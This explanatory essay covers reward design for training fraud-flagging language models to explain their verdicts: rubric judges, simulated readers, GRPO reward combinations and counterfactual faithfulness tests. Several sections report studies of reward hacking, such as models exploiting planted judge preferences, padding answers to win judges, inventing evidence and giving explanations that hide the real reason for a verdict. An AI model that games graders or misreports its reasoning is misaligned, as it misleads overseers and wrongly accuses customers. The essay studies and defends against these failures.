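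The simulator then served as the grader. If $q$ is the predicted probability that a reader would answer correctly, the reward is

$$r = \max(1+\log q,\ -5)$$

A hint with $q=0.9$ gets a reward of about 0.89, one with $q=0.5$ gets 0.31, and one with $q=0.1$ gets −1.30. Because of the logarithm, misleading most readers lowers the reward more than helping most readers raises it. Shu and colleagues used this reward in GRPO, with eight hints per post and a small length penalty.

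They tested the result on 693 new participants, who made 7,455 decisions. With hints from the trained model, estimated accuracy was 63.7%. When decisions by a language model playing a participant replaced the human data, estimated accuracy was only 55.1%. The language model's decisions were right 76.4% of the time, so the simulator was trained on decisions that already reflected much of the information human readers needed to be given.

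This is a reason to be careful about using a language model in place of a person to save money. *FaithLens* (2025), on detecting unsupported statements in AI-written text, rewards an explanation if it lets a weaker language model reach the right answer. That may well select for informative explanations, but a weak model may not be confused by the same things as a person.

Training on an ordinary AI judge's choices did even worse, with an estimated human accuracy of 51.0%. When the judge, Qwen 3.6, chose the better of two hints, it picked hints that suggested a human author in over 83% of cases, even for posts that GPT-5.4 had written.

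The 63.7% is a real improvement on a difficult task, but is still below the 76.4% that the language model reached by itself. Some of the gain may also come from hints that reveal the model's guess. Shu and colleagues note that "neatly balanced emotional contrasts" suggests AI, while "informal emotive language" suggests a person, even when both describe the same words. If the model mostly learned to match its tone to its guess, readers were following that guess more than understanding the post.

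For fraud, the simulator would have to learn from analysts. At two minutes per decision, 21,263 decisions would take them about 700 hours. The results would probably not apply to customers, who know less about fraud and have a stake in the outcome.

### How a model games each grader

If a program gives points for known signals, a model can list the same keywords under every order, such as "new email, failed payments, hosting IP, address mismatch", and get points for whichever are true. Penalties for false items discourage this, but a list of true facts can still score well without any argument.

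The weaknesses of a language-model judge are harder to predict, and in normal training nobody knows which of them the model has found. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore planted known weaknesses. In their environment, CHERRL, each output gets its normal score from a judge, plus a bonus of 0.5 if it contains a chosen feature. The feature could be particular words, a blessing, praise for the answer itself or a fixed layout. The team kept the bonus separate from the normal score, so they could see when the model began to collect the bonus while the normal score stalled or fell.

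Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the planted preference in six of eight runs. Learning to use blessings on health questions took 68 training steps. Favoured words took 91 steps on health questions and 116 on general instructions, a layout took 301, and self-praise took 460 and 478. The model learned to exploit a preference sooner if the preferred feature already tended to occur in good answers. Self-praise was rarer in good answers than in bad ones, so normal training worked against it at first. Training on health questions with the self-praise bonus lowered the model's score on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without the bonus raised it to 47.4.

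In a fraud model, then, the most worrying preferences are for features that already accompany good explanations. Confident phrasing could be one such feature, since an analyst or a model is likely to sound surest about the most obvious frauds. The rubrics that Sodhi and colleagues extracted from one OpenAI reward model described a preference for a confident tone and for concrete content, "even if minor inaccuracies". Explanation B would fit that preference fairly well.

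Longer explanations tend to contain more invented detail. Mahmoud and colleagues used a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, in one of their medical runs, and its decisions mostly matched the panel's. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts, but without it the same judges preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also much longer and less accurate, with more false claims. This evidence is only correlational, but it is plausible that when nearly all the points are for including things, a model learns to write more to earn them.

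With a weak judge, the model also exploited plain grading errors. Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the model had newly satisfied since the last check and measured the share that the whole panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% during medical training, while with GPT-OSS-120B it stayed between 15% and 21%.

Judges can also miss what an explanation leaves out. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies decisions that follow written rules, such as whether a policy covers a claim. In its opening example, a model correctly rejects a claim but cites a missed deadline that a waiver had excused. The valid reason was that the policy didn't cover the loss. Across six models, 40.2% of correct answers had an incomplete justification according to the paper's checks, which agreed with human reviewers on 84.2% of a sample.

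Zhao and colleagues then tested whether 17 existing judges and reward models could tell complete justifications from incomplete ones. When the answers were all correct, the best evaluator reached an AUROC of 57.69%, where 50% is chance. GPT-5.6 Sol got 70.19% on a mixture of right and wrong answers but only 53.44% on correct ones, so it seems to have relied heavily on whether the answer was right. A reward model they trained on labelled justifications reached 69.24%, better but still far from reliable.

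The evaluators had to work out for themselves which reasons a complete justification needed. A judge with a good fraud rubric has an easier job, at least for omissions the rubric mentions. The judge would still have trouble noticing that explanation A leaves out the hosting company, because none of the six criteria requires an explanation to include every important signal.

A different weakness of a simulated reader is that it can reward invented evidence. The reward rises when the reader becomes more likely to decide correctly, so a model can raise it on a fraudulent order by inventing a chargeback. The same invention lowers the reward on an honest order, but a model that can guess the outcome fairly well could learn to invent evidence that supports its guess. Shu and colleagues' hints left less room for this because they only pointed to features of a text the reader could see. A developer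 of a fraud-flagging model would have to combine the simulated reader with a program that checks the facts.

### Checking the grader before and during training

Before training, a few fraud analysts should score a sample of explanations with the same rubric, and the developer should compare their answers with the grader's for each criterion. Overall agreement can mislead. If 90% of explanations meet a criterion, a grader that always answers yes will agree with the analysts 90% of the time and catch no failures. The developer should therefore check how many of the explanations the analysts failed were also failed by the grader. Giving the grader examples of graded work may help a little. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test on students' chemistry answers, five examples raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%.

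Deliberately bad explanations are easy to write and often more informative. One can take explanation A and change two failed payments to five, add a chargeback, attach it to a different order, reverse its conclusion, or replace it with a list of keywords. Each change should lower the score on the criterion it was meant to break. Another useful test is to pad the text with true but irrelevant facts, or make it sound more certain, and see whether the score rises. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues for repairing a rubric's defects before training begins, since most existing remedies act only when the model is already being optimized against the rubric.

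During training, a stronger judge from a different model family should regularly grade some of the same outputs. In *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini provided the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much, graded a separate set of questions every 20 steps. On medical questions, both scores rose at first. At about step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72%. When the scores move in opposite directions like this, the model is probably exploiting a flaw in the training reward. A constant gap between the scores may only mean that one judge is stricter.

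Both judges need to see the same outputs. Rao and Callison-Burch checked their training gain with GPT-5.4-mini, but had it grade newly generated answers. The gain shrank from 0.039 to 0.023 and was no longer statistically clear. Because both the answers and the judge had changed, they couldn't tell which caused the drop.

Yang and colleagues also tried a remedy, which is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, using the same selection for all outputs in a group. A trick that satisfies one criterion then stops paying every time. On science questions, the stronger judge's average score late in training was 7 points higher than without the change. Its score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5, so this slows the gaming but doesn't stop it. With only six criteria, as in the fraud rubric, there would also be little to leave out. (Yang and colleagues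 always kept at least three.)

Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the trained model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured the probability the same model assigned to those answers without the rubric. As the model learns what the rubric requires, its behavior with and without the rubric becomes more alike. Under the weak judge, this progress stopped or reversed partway through training, within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked.

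It helps to compare outputs from different stages of training. Monitors that checked one response at a time missed the gaming in three of Wang and colleagues' six runs. An AI agent that compared early and late outputs found it in all six, with an average error of 20 steps. For a fraud model, it helps to plot the length of explanations, the number of facts cited, the share that open with the same phrase, and the rate of false statements, as measured by a program that isn't used in the reward.

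### What moved the verdict stays out of sight

None of the three graders can check faithfulness, because they see only the case and the text. If one version of the fraud model flagged the order because of the email address and the failed payments, and another flagged it because of the hosting company, both could write explanation A word for word and get the same score from any of the graders.

Shin and Kim acknowledge this about their own reward, which they say measures support in the record rather than causation. They also removed the stored representations of the events their model had cited, had it answer again, and found no detectable effect on the answer. The model still had a summary of the whole record, so the cited events may have affected the answer through that summary.

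Adding a criterion such as "gives the model's real reason" wouldn't help. A judge would have to guess the real reason from the record and the text, and would probably pick the most convincing one. A rubric can even make explanations less truthful. If a slight mismatch between the customer's name and email address decided the verdict, saying so might earn few points for relevance. Citing the failed payments instead would earn more, and training would reinforce the substitution.

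## Combining the explanation score with the verdict reward

In its usual form, GRPO learns from one number per output, so a developer who scores both the verdict and the explanation has to decide how much each should count. Let $v$ be the verdict score, which is 1 if the verdict matches the bank's label and 0 if it doesn't, and let $e$ be the explanation's rubric score, from 0 to 1. The simplest rule is a weighted sum, in which the verdict has a weight of $w$ and the explanation has the rest:

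$$r = wv + (1-w)e$$

*Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* weights a list of criteria. A frozen language-model judge scores each criterion using reference material that the trained model never receives.

Under a gate, the explanation earns points only if the verdict is right:

$$r = v\,(w + (1-w)e)$$

Setting $w$ to 0 in this formula gives the product $r = ve$, so a correct verdict gets no reward without a good explanation. A developer can also keep the scores separate, rewarding the verdict's tokens with $v$ and the explanation's tokens with $e$.

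OpenEnv's *Rubrics*, the documentation of an open-source library for building training environments, describes ready-made components for weighted sums and gates. The gate turns any score below a chosen threshold into 0, and another component runs checks in order and stops at the first 0. In the programming example, code that doesn't compile gets 0 and the later checks never run. If a fraud team checked the verdict first, a judge wouldn't have to read the explanations of wrong verdicts.

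### One group under each rule

Suppose the model writes four outputs for a fraudulent order. Two flag the order, one with a poor explanation and one with a good one. The other two wrongly clear it, one of them with a very well-argued explanation. A wrong verdict can come with a high explanation score because the rubric covers the facts and the argument, not the outcome. The table shows each reward at equal weights, $w=0.5$, with the GRPO advantage in brackets.

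| Output | $v$ | $e$ | Weighted sum | Gate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, poorly explained | 1 | 0.2 | 0.60 (+0.28) | 0.60 (+0.58) | 0.20 (−0.15) |
| Right, well explained | 1 | 0.8 | 0.90 (+1.39) | 0.90 (+1.35) | 0.80 (+1.68) |
| Wrong, well explained | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 (−0.28) | 0 (−0.96) | 0 (−0.76) |
| Wrong, poorly explained | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 (−1.39) | 0 (−0.96) | 0 (−0.76) |

With the weighted sum, the correct but poorly explained output beats the wrong but eloquent one, 0.60 to 0.45. The gap narrows as the verdict's weight falls, and the two outputs tie when

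$$w + 0.2(1-w) = 0.9(1-w), \qquad w = \frac{0.7}{1.7} \approx 0.41$$

Below that weight, the order reverses. At $w=0.3$, the eloquent mistake earns 0.63 and the correct verdict 0.44. Their advantages are +0.40 and −0.40, so training would make the mistake more likely and the correct output less likely. An output with a correct verdict earns more than one with a wrong verdict and an explanation that scores $d$ points higher if $w$ is above $d/(1+d)$. Since $d$ can't be more than 1, any weight above one half puts every correct verdict ahead of every wrong one.

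The gate ranks right verdicts above wrong ones at any positive weight. However, it gives both wrong outputs the same reward, so the model learns nothing about how to explain a wrong verdict. Inventing a chargeback in one of them would not have lowered its reward. This is a serious gap for fraud models, because most of the flags from Lin and colleagues' models were false alarms, and an honest customer may have to respond to the explanation.

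The product has the same gap, and it can also penalize an output whose verdict is right. The correct but poorly explained output gets 0.20, below the group's average of 0.25, so training makes it less likely. The wrong outputs have larger negative advantages, so the model still learns to flag the order, but less directly. In this group, a gate that gives the verdict itself a tenth of the points is enough to avoid the penalty.

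With separate rewards, the verdict tokens have advantages of +1 in the two right outputs and −1 in the two wrong ones, regardless of the explanations. The explanation tokens have advantages of −1.15, +0.82, +1.15 and −0.82, in the order of the table. The largest advantage, +1.15, goes to the eloquent argument for clearing a fraudulent order. If the explanation comes before the verdict, making that argument more likely can also make the wrong verdict more likely, so the explanation reward can still affect the verdict. Comparing explanations only among outputs with the right verdict could avoid this, but the model would again learn nothing about explanations in the other outputs.

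### When every verdict is the same

The weight protects the verdict only in groups that contain both right and wrong verdicts. Suppose all four verdicts are correct and the explanation scores are still 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3. Every output now gets the same $w$ points for its verdict, and GRPO computes

$$A_i = \frac{\big(w+(1-w)e_i\big) - \big(w+(1-w)\bar e\big)}{(1-w)\,\sigma_e} = \frac{e_i-\bar e}{\sigma_e}$$

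where $\bar e$ is the average explanation score (0.55) and $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of those scores (0.30). The weight has disappeared. The advantages are −1.15, +0.82, +1.15 and −0.82, and they are the same whether the explanation counts for half of the reward or for 1% of it. A developer who gives the explanation a tiny weight as a tiebreaker will find that, in a group like this, it drives the whole update.

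Groups in which all eight outputs are right become more common as the model improves. If the model is right about an order 90% of the time, and its eight outputs are independent, all eight will be right in 43% of groups. At 95% accuracy the figure is 66%, and at 99% it is 92%. Late in training, most of what the model learns from easy orders may therefore come from the explanation score, even if the developer thinks of the run as fraud training with a minor adjustment to style.

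Small differences in score can also become large differences in advantage. If a judge gives four nearly identical explanations 0.80, 0.81, 0.80 and 0.79, their advantages are 0, +1.41, 0 and −1.41. Random noise averages out over many groups, but a consistent bias, such as the OpenAI reward model's preference for a confident tone, pushes training in the same direction every time.

The weight also cancels when every verdict in a group is wrong. Under a weighted sum, the model then learns to write better explanations for wrong verdicts. Lin and colleagues' trained models still missed more than half of the frauds in the test set, so such groups would probably be common for the hardest orders. A gate is clearly better here, because every output gets 0 and the group has no effect. It doesn't help when every verdict is right, because it then gives the same reward as the weighted sum.

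A simple remedy is to subtract the group's average and leave out the division. With a verdict weight of 0.9, the advantages in the all-correct group then shrink to between −0.035 and +0.035, while those in the mixed group are between 0.41 and 0.48 in size. The explanation score still has an effect when the verdicts agree, but only in proportion to its weight. Another option is to choose training cases on which the model's verdicts still vary, though this leaves fewer cases for learning explanations.

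A model learns nothing from a reward component that every output earns, whatever its weight, as with Lin and colleagues' format reward. The same is true of criteria within a rubric. In the fraud rubric from the previous section, suppose every explanation names a field, says why a fact matters and gives reasons that fit the verdict. Those three criteria hold half of the positive points, but the model now learns only from the criteria on correct values, contrary evidence and invented facts. The criteria that train the model therefore change as it improves, even if nobody edits the rubric. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method that shifts training towards the criteria a model can still learn from, while keeping the human weights for evaluation.

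A component can also become ineffective by accident. In one example in OpenEnv's documentation, a judge rates an explanation's clarity from 0 to 10, and the number is then clamped to the range from 0 to 1, according to a comment in the code. If that comment is literally right, ratings of 2 and 9 both become 1. Nearly every explanation would then get full marks for clarity, so the criterion would have almost no effect on training.

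A component has no effect while every output earns it, but it can still be worth keeping because it strongly penalizes an output that later fails to earn it. If one output in a group of eight breaks the required format and everything else is equal, that output gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38, however small the format reward is.

### How explanation points can shift the verdict

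Even with a sensible weight, the explanation reward can change which orders a model flags. The model can usually cite definite signals when it flags an order, but when it clears one, it may only be able to report that nothing looks wrong. Suppose a typical explanation scores 0.8 when the model flags and 0.4 when it clears, and the model estimates the probability of fraud as $p$. With equal weights of 0.5, the expected reward is $0.5p + 0.4$ for flagging and $0.5(1-p) + 0.2$ for clearing, so flagging has the higher expected reward whenever $p$ is above 0.3.

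With a reward for the verdict alone, the threshold would be 0.5. The other rules fall in between:

| Rule | Flagging pays above |
|---|---|
| Verdict alone | 0.50 |
| Gate, equal weights | 0.44 |
| Product | 0.33 |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.30 |

So a model can learn to accuse more customers without getting worse at estimating fraud, because accusations are easier to explain well. Raising the verdict's weight to 0.9 moves the threshold back to about 0.48. A better fix might be to write the rubric so that a good explanation for clearing an order can score as high as a good explanation for flagging one, and to check the average scores for both. If the rubric favours reassuring explanations, the model can instead learn to accuse fewer customers.

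Published examples of mixed rewards for fraud are small. Chakravyuh, an entry in the OpenEnv Hackathon 2026, simulates scams on India's UPI instant-payment system. According to its project page, *Multi-Agent UPI Fraud Arena* (2026), a small language model learns to write scam scripts, and a 7-billion-parameter model learns to detect scams through GRPO with an eight-part rubric. The first version of the detector, which the project page describes as reward-hacked, caught 100% of the scams but flagged 36% of the harmless scenarios. The second version caught 99.3% of the scams and flagged 6.7% of the harmless scenarios.

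Each of the eight parts has its own adjustable weight, and a visitor can score the same output with both versions' reward profiles, which suggests that the team changed the weights. The project page doesn't name the parts or give their weights, so it provides no evidence that points for explanations caused the false alarms. Too large a reward for caught scams, or too small a penalty for false alarms, could produce the same result.

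The improvement looks large, but the benchmark has only 175 scenarios, and the percentages are consistent with only about 30 of them being harmless and two of those being wrongly flagged. If so, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 22%. The first version still shows the risk of measuring only the share of scams caught, because it would have looked perfect by that measure.

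InvoiceGuard, also built with OpenEnv for the hackathon, trains a 4-billion-parameter model to investigate mismatched invoices. InvoiceGuard has 22 tasks, from clean matches to fraud-like patterns such as a purchase split over several invoices. InvoiceGuard's *Environment Explainability* lists the weights in its score:

| Component | Weight |
|---|---|
| Correct decision | 0.35 |
| Correct type of problem | 0.20 |
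| Sufficient evidence | 0.15 |
| Quality of the investigation | 0.10 |
| Quality of the explanation | 0.10 |
| Efficiency | 0.10 |

With a weight of 0.10, the explanation can't outweigh the decision by itself, but all the components other than the decision can together. An output with the wrong decision and the wrong type of problem can still score up to 0.45, more than the 0.35 for a correct decision and nothing else. If several attempts at a task make the same decision after the same investigation, differences in their explanation scores could determine the entire GRPO update, as in the all-correct group above.

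A program computes the whole score, including the part for "clear, policy-aware reasoning". It probably looks for particular words or policy names, so a model could score well by listing keywords. Most of the reported progress is in finishing the task. InvoiceGuard's *OpenEnv Round 2 Demo* describes an untrained model that tends to use up its 12 steps investigating, while the model trained on examples decides within three to five. *Multi-Agent RL Environment*, another small invoice project, also includes explanation quality in its reward, alongside the decision, the amount, the reason code and the process. None of these projects reports a comparison with and without the explanation score, so they show how developers combine rewards but provide little evidence about whether the combination works.

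### Separate rewards for separate tokens

The most detailed published design is TELL, a detector of AI-written text described in *Show, Don't TELL* (Creo and Ranganath, 2026). Creo and Ranganath argue that a professor who sees "95% AI" cannot defend that number at a hearing. TELL copies out the document and marks suspicious or reassuring phrases as it goes. It gives each mark a label (AI or human), a reason and a score from 0 to 1, then ends with an overall verdict that has the same three parts.

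GPT-OSS-120B, a 120-billion-parameter open model, was first trained on about 2,300 examples, mostly annotations that GPT-5.5 had written. This taught it the format but not much about detection, and its AUROC was only 0.638. It was then trained using GRPO with a different reward for each kind of token. Most of the rewards depend on a credibility score $c$ from a frozen judge, Grok-4.1-Fast, which gives 0 to vague or mistaken reasons and 1 to undeniable ones.

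| Tokens | Reward |
|---|---|
| Copied text | None |
| Markup | A small fixed bonus |
| Label | $c$ if it matches the document's true origin, $1-c$ if it doesn't |
| Reason | $c$, multiplied by a quality factor for length and repetition |
| Written score $\hat s$ | $1-\lvert\hat s-c\rvert$ |

GRPO compares the label, reason and score in each output separately with those in other outputs, so an output can be rewarded for its label and penalized for its reason. Creo and Ranganath found that using a single advantage for all tokens made the format collapse. A bad verdict lowered the probability of every token in the output, including correctly copied text and markup that the model should produce whatever its verdict.

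An earlier attempt that gave 0 to every output with a formatting error failed completely for a similar reason. The error was often one missing comma, but the penalty applied to every token. TELL eventually repaired small errors automatically and trained on the repaired outputs. It reports no figures for either failure, and it is unusually vulnerable to formatting errors because its model copies a whole document. A fraud model that writes a paragraph and one word has much less formatting to get wrong, and Lin and colleagues' models kept their tags intact under a single reward.

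The printed reward for a wrong label, $1-c$, seems to contain a mistake. Creo and Ranganath explain that a wrong label should get only a small penalty if the reason is credible, because a human text can contain a phrase that looks like AI, and the strongest penalty if the reason is weak. But $1-c$ does the opposite, giving a wrong label 0.1 if the reason is credible ($c=0.9$) and 0.9 if it is weak ($c=0.1$). A reward of $c-1$ would match the description, giving −0.1 and −0.9. Since the trained detector works well, the error may be only in the paper, but anyone copying the method for fraud should check the sign.

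The rule for written scores rewards the model for predicting how credible the judge will find its reason, and the judge rates the overall verdict in the same way. A score of 0.91 therefore means something like "this explanation is convincing", but an analyst would read it as "91% of such orders are fraudulent". A fraud team that wants a probability should reward the model for scores that match outcomes.

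TELL also adds variety to groups where the model keeps giving the same wrong answer, by inserting the document's true origin into the model's reasoning in some outputs. The model then gives the correct label more often, so GRPO has correct outputs to reinforce. But the reasons in those outputs support an answer that the program supplied, and the model earns credibility points for making them convincing. A fraud model trained this way would practice using the record to justify a verdict it had been given, which is a problem if the explanation is supposed to report what led to the verdict.

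After GRPO, TELL had an AUROC of 0.927 on 5,000 test documents, slightly higher than MAGE (0.913) and Pangram-EditLens (0.911). At a threshold where it wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, it caught 63.8% of AI texts, compared with 59.0% for the next best detector. The test documents came from the same ten public collections as the training documents, which probably favours TELL over detectors trained on other data. Even so, TELL was evidently able to write annotations and still be competitively accurate. The paper has no version trained without the explanation rewards, so it is unknown whether they improved accuracy.

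Creo and Ranganath assessed the quality of TELL's explanations by comparing its comments on 200 documents with those of human experts, five per document. Five language models judged the pairs with the authorship hidden and chose TELL's comments 72.3% of the time on average. The rates for individual models ranged from 66.3% to 78.3%.

TELL's win rate against the human experts is weaker evidence than it sounds, because TELL had been trained for the approval of a language model and the experts had not written for these judges. One judge, GPT-OSS-120B, was TELL's starting model, and the judge most favourable to TELL, GPT-5.4-mini, was related to the models that wrote its training examples. TELL's comments were also 24% longer, and Mahmoud and colleagues had found judges preferring longer but less accurate answers. The paper acknowledges that no people judged the comments, for lack of money. The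 judges were asked about concreteness, falsifiability, coherence, plausibility and grounding, so the win rate doesn't measure whether the reasons TELL gave affected its verdict.

One of the paper's showcase explanations illustrates the difficulty. TELL correctly attributes the opening of *Harry Potter* to a human, and even identifies it as probably the original published text. But one of its listed reasons is that the last sentence is awkward without a full stop after "Dudley", a name in the middle of the sentence, where a full stop would be wrong.

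### Separate parameters for correctness and style

Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026), in *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, apply the rewards at different times and to different parameters of the model. Their system, LEXMA, decides mortgage applications and explains each decision to a loan officer or to the applicant. It uses Qwen3-4B with two adapters, one for correctness and one for tone. Adapters are small sets of extra parameters that developers can train without changing the rest of the model.

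The model first learned the format from 30,000 cases with explanations by GPT-5. In the next stage, on 15,000 cases, GRPO trained only the correctness adapter, with a reward of 1 for a decision that matched the lender's and 0 otherwise. The last stage used 1,000 cases and trained only the tone adapter. The correctness adapter stayed switched on but frozen, and the reward depended only on the explanation to the applicant:

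$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{reading grade} \le 8] + \min(1,\ 4d)$$

The first term is 1 if a standard readability formula puts the text at or below an American eighth-grade level. In the second, $d$ is the share of tokens in polite expressions such as "thank you" and "please". A simple program computes both terms, which avoids the expense of a judge and the risk that the judge is fooled. Cheng and colleagues' version of GRPO subtracts the group's average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

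Rewarding only correct decisions made the explanations harder to read. The average reading grade rose from 6.9 in the original model to 9.4 after the correctness stage, and the share of polite tokens fell from 22% to 17%. The tone stage brought the reading grade down to 6.0 and the share of polite tokens back to 22%. Under the applicant's prompt, the F1 score for decisions rose from 0.73 to 0.89 after the correctness stage, close to XGBoost's 0.92, and stayed there after the tone stage. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the tone reward changed the style without materially changing the decisions.

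The other measures they print tell a different story. During the tone stage, precision fell from 0.898 to 0.830 while recall rose from 0.889 to 0.967, where recall is the share of applications approved by the lender that the model also approved. Lenders approved about 75% of the applications, so one can work out what happened to 1,000 of them:

| Per 1,000 applications, applicant's prompt | Before tone stage | After tone stage |
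|---|---|---|
| Model approves | 742 | 874 |
| Correct approvals, of 750 | 667 | 725 |
| Wrong approvals, of 250 | 76 | 149 |

The share of lender-denied applications that the model approved almost doubled, from 30% to 59%. F1 did not reflect this because the extra correct approvals offset the extra wrong ones, and F1 does not count correct denials.

The likely cause is that approvals are easier to write politely. "Congratulations" and "thank you" fit naturally into an approval, while a denial has to explain what is wrong with somebody's finances. In the tone stage, GRPO reinforced whole outputs, including the decision, and the reward didn't penalise wrong decisions. Freezing the correctness adapter didn't freeze the decision, because the tone adapter also affects the model's output. The result is the threshold shift described earlier, here towards leniency. Cheng and colleagues didn't test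 this mechanism, so it is a guess, but the change in the approval rate follows from their figures.

Under the loan officer's prompt, the tone adapter barely changed the decisions, but the officer's version of LEXMA doesn't use that adapter. The officer's version approves about 739 of 1,000 applications and the applicant's version approves 874, so the officer and the applicant would receive different decisions on at least one application in eight. The separate adapters were meant to prevent this. The obvious fix is to generate the decision once and have the tone adapter rewrite only the explanation. The model could then no longer reach a different decision, though it could still explain the decision badly.

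Three loan professionals preferred the trained model's explanations to the original model's in 24 of 30 comparisons, and people recruited online preferred them in 418 of 536. However, the online participants had to choose the message they would rather receive as the applicant. By the same arithmetic, the original model approves only about 582 of 1,000 applications under this prompt, so in many pairs the trained model may have granted a loan that the original refused, and some of the preference is probably for the loan. A fairer comparison would use only pairs in which both models made the same decision. It would also include the version from before the tone stage, to separate the effect of the tone reward from the rest of the training.

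Similarly, a rubric could lead a fraud model to clear too many orders if it rewards polite, readable messages, or to flag too many if it rewards definite signals. F1 might not reveal either problem.

### A cautious reward for fraud flags

None of these projects compared the ways of combining scores on fraud records, so the choice rests mostly on arithmetic and on experience from other tasks. A reasonable starting point is a gate for the merits of an explanation, with a penalty for false statements that applies whether or not the verdict is right:

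$$r = v\,(w + (1-w)e) - \lambda f$$

Here $f$ is 1 if a program finds a statement in the explanation that contradicts the record or isn't in it, and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. With $w=0.7$ and $\lambda=0.3$, a correct verdict always earns at least 0.4, even if its explanation contains an invented fact. A wrong verdict earns 0 without an invented fact and −0.3 with one. So the model can't gain by giving a wrong verdict to improve its explanation score, and the penalty still discourages it from inventing evidence against a customer it wrongly suspects. The rubric score $e$ should then not penalise invented facts, or the reward would penalise them twice when the verdict is right.

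Leaving out the division by the group's standard deviation keeps the reward weights meaningful when all the verdicts in a group agree. Recording each reward component separately during training, along with how much it varies within groups, also helps, because a component that doesn't vary within a group provides no training signal.

A check that takes even less work would have caught the problem in LEXMA. Before adding the explanation reward, the developer can run the model on a fixed set of orders and record the share it flags among honest orders and among fraudulent ones. If either share changes when the developer repeats the run after adding the reward, the reward has changed the model's decisions as well as its explanations.

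## Testing stated reasons by changing the case

One can test whether a stated reason affected a verdict by changing the fact it refers to and running the model again. If the failed payments led the model to flag the 84-dollar order, the same order without them should get a lower fraud probability. The test doesn't require looking inside the model, so an outside auditor who can submit edited orders can run it as well as the developer can.

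### The procedure

1. Run the model on the original order several times. Keep the explanation to be tested, and record the verdicts and the average fraud probability.
2. List the factors the explanation cites, and find the fields of the record that express each one.
3. For each factor, make a copy of the order in which only that factor has a different, realistic value. An email address first seen 3 days ago might become one first seen 900 days ago.
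4. Run each copy as often as the original, and note how far the average probability moves.
5. Do the same for the factors the explanation leaves out, and compare.

Listing the factors is hard because a model words the same reason differently each time. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) asked language models which three facts about a client had most influenced their choice of a financial adviser. When the researchers repeated the same question, 93% of the entries changed if the models used their own words, compared with 24% if they had to pick from a fixed list of field names.

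A fixed list is convenient for testing, but analysts and customers read prose, which the list may not match. A second model can instead extract the cited factors from the prose. Arunkumar V labelled 200 explanations of refused applications by hand, and extraction by Qwen3-14B led to the same final score as the human labels 95% of the time. If an explanation cites an invented fact, the application has no matching field to edit, so the tester has to delete the fact from the explanation instead.

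Pawar and colleagues turn the results into two scores. Let $x$ be the original case, $y$ the model's original verdict and $M$ the model. For a factor $f$, $x_{-f}$ is the case with only that factor changed, and $x_{+f}$ is the case with that factor kept and the other changeable facts removed. With $n$ reruns, the scores are

$$N(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[M(x_{-f}^{(t)}) \neq y\big], \qquad S(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[M(x_{+f}^{(t)}) = y\big]$$

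Necessity, $N$, is the share of reruns in which changing the factor changes the verdict. Sufficiency, $S$, is the share in which the factor alone preserves the verdict. Pawar and colleagues used three reruns per edit.

A fraud model also gives a probability, and a fall from 0.91 to 0.55 would interest an auditor even though the verdict stays the same. With $\bar p$ for the average probability of fraud, the corresponding measures are

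$$\Delta_N(f) = \bar p(x) - \bar p(x_{-f}), \qquad \Delta_S(f) = \bar p(x) - \bar p(x_{+f})$$

A large $\Delta_N$ means the factor mattered, and a $\Delta_S$ near zero means it was nearly enough by itself. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) credits this version to DeYoung and colleagues' ERASER benchmark, which applied it to highlighted words in a text and called the necessity measure "comprehensiveness".

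### What moved the 84-dollar order

The explanation cited the 3-day-old email address and the two failed payments. The tester edits these two factors and also the IP address, which the explanation didn't mention:

| Edit | Fraud probability | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | |
| No failed payments | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Older email address | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| Both of these edits | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| Residential IP address | 0.32 | 0.59 |

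With a threshold of 0.5, the model still flags the order when either or both of the cited factors are edited, but clears it when the IP address no longer belongs to a hosting company. The cited factors weren't enough for a flag, since both are still present in the last row, where the model clears the order.

The explanation was plausible and grounded, but it left out the factor that mattered. An analyst who trusted it would look into the failed payments instead of finding out why the customer's traffic comes through a hosting company. The reason could be innocent, such as a company VPN.

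### Omitted factors and idle factors

The explanation is incomplete because it omits the hosting company, and unsound because it cites two factors that had almost no effect on the decision. These faults need different tests. Editing only the cited factors would have shown that those two had little effect, but the tester would still not know what caused the flag. Finding an omission requires editing facts that are not in the explanation.

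For an auditor, omissions are probably the more serious fault, because they can hide reliance on something the model should not use, such as a nationality guessed from the customer's name. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* gives an example in which GPT-5.2 had to choose between doing nothing, which would kill four men, and acting, which would kill four women. It did nothing and explained that it avoids taking active measures when the numbers are equal, but it acted when the genders were swapped.

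*Walk the Talk?* (2025), by Katie Matton and colleagues, turns this comparison into a score. The method estimates how much each factor affects the answer and how often it appears as a reason in explanations, then measures how well the two agree. Luo and colleagues measure agreement with a simple correlation. In the 84-dollar order, the drops for the IP address, email address and failed payments are 0.59, 0.02 and 0.01, and these factors appear as reasons in the explanation 0, 1 and 1 times. The correlation is almost exactly −1, the worst possible value, though three factors are too few for a reliable figure.

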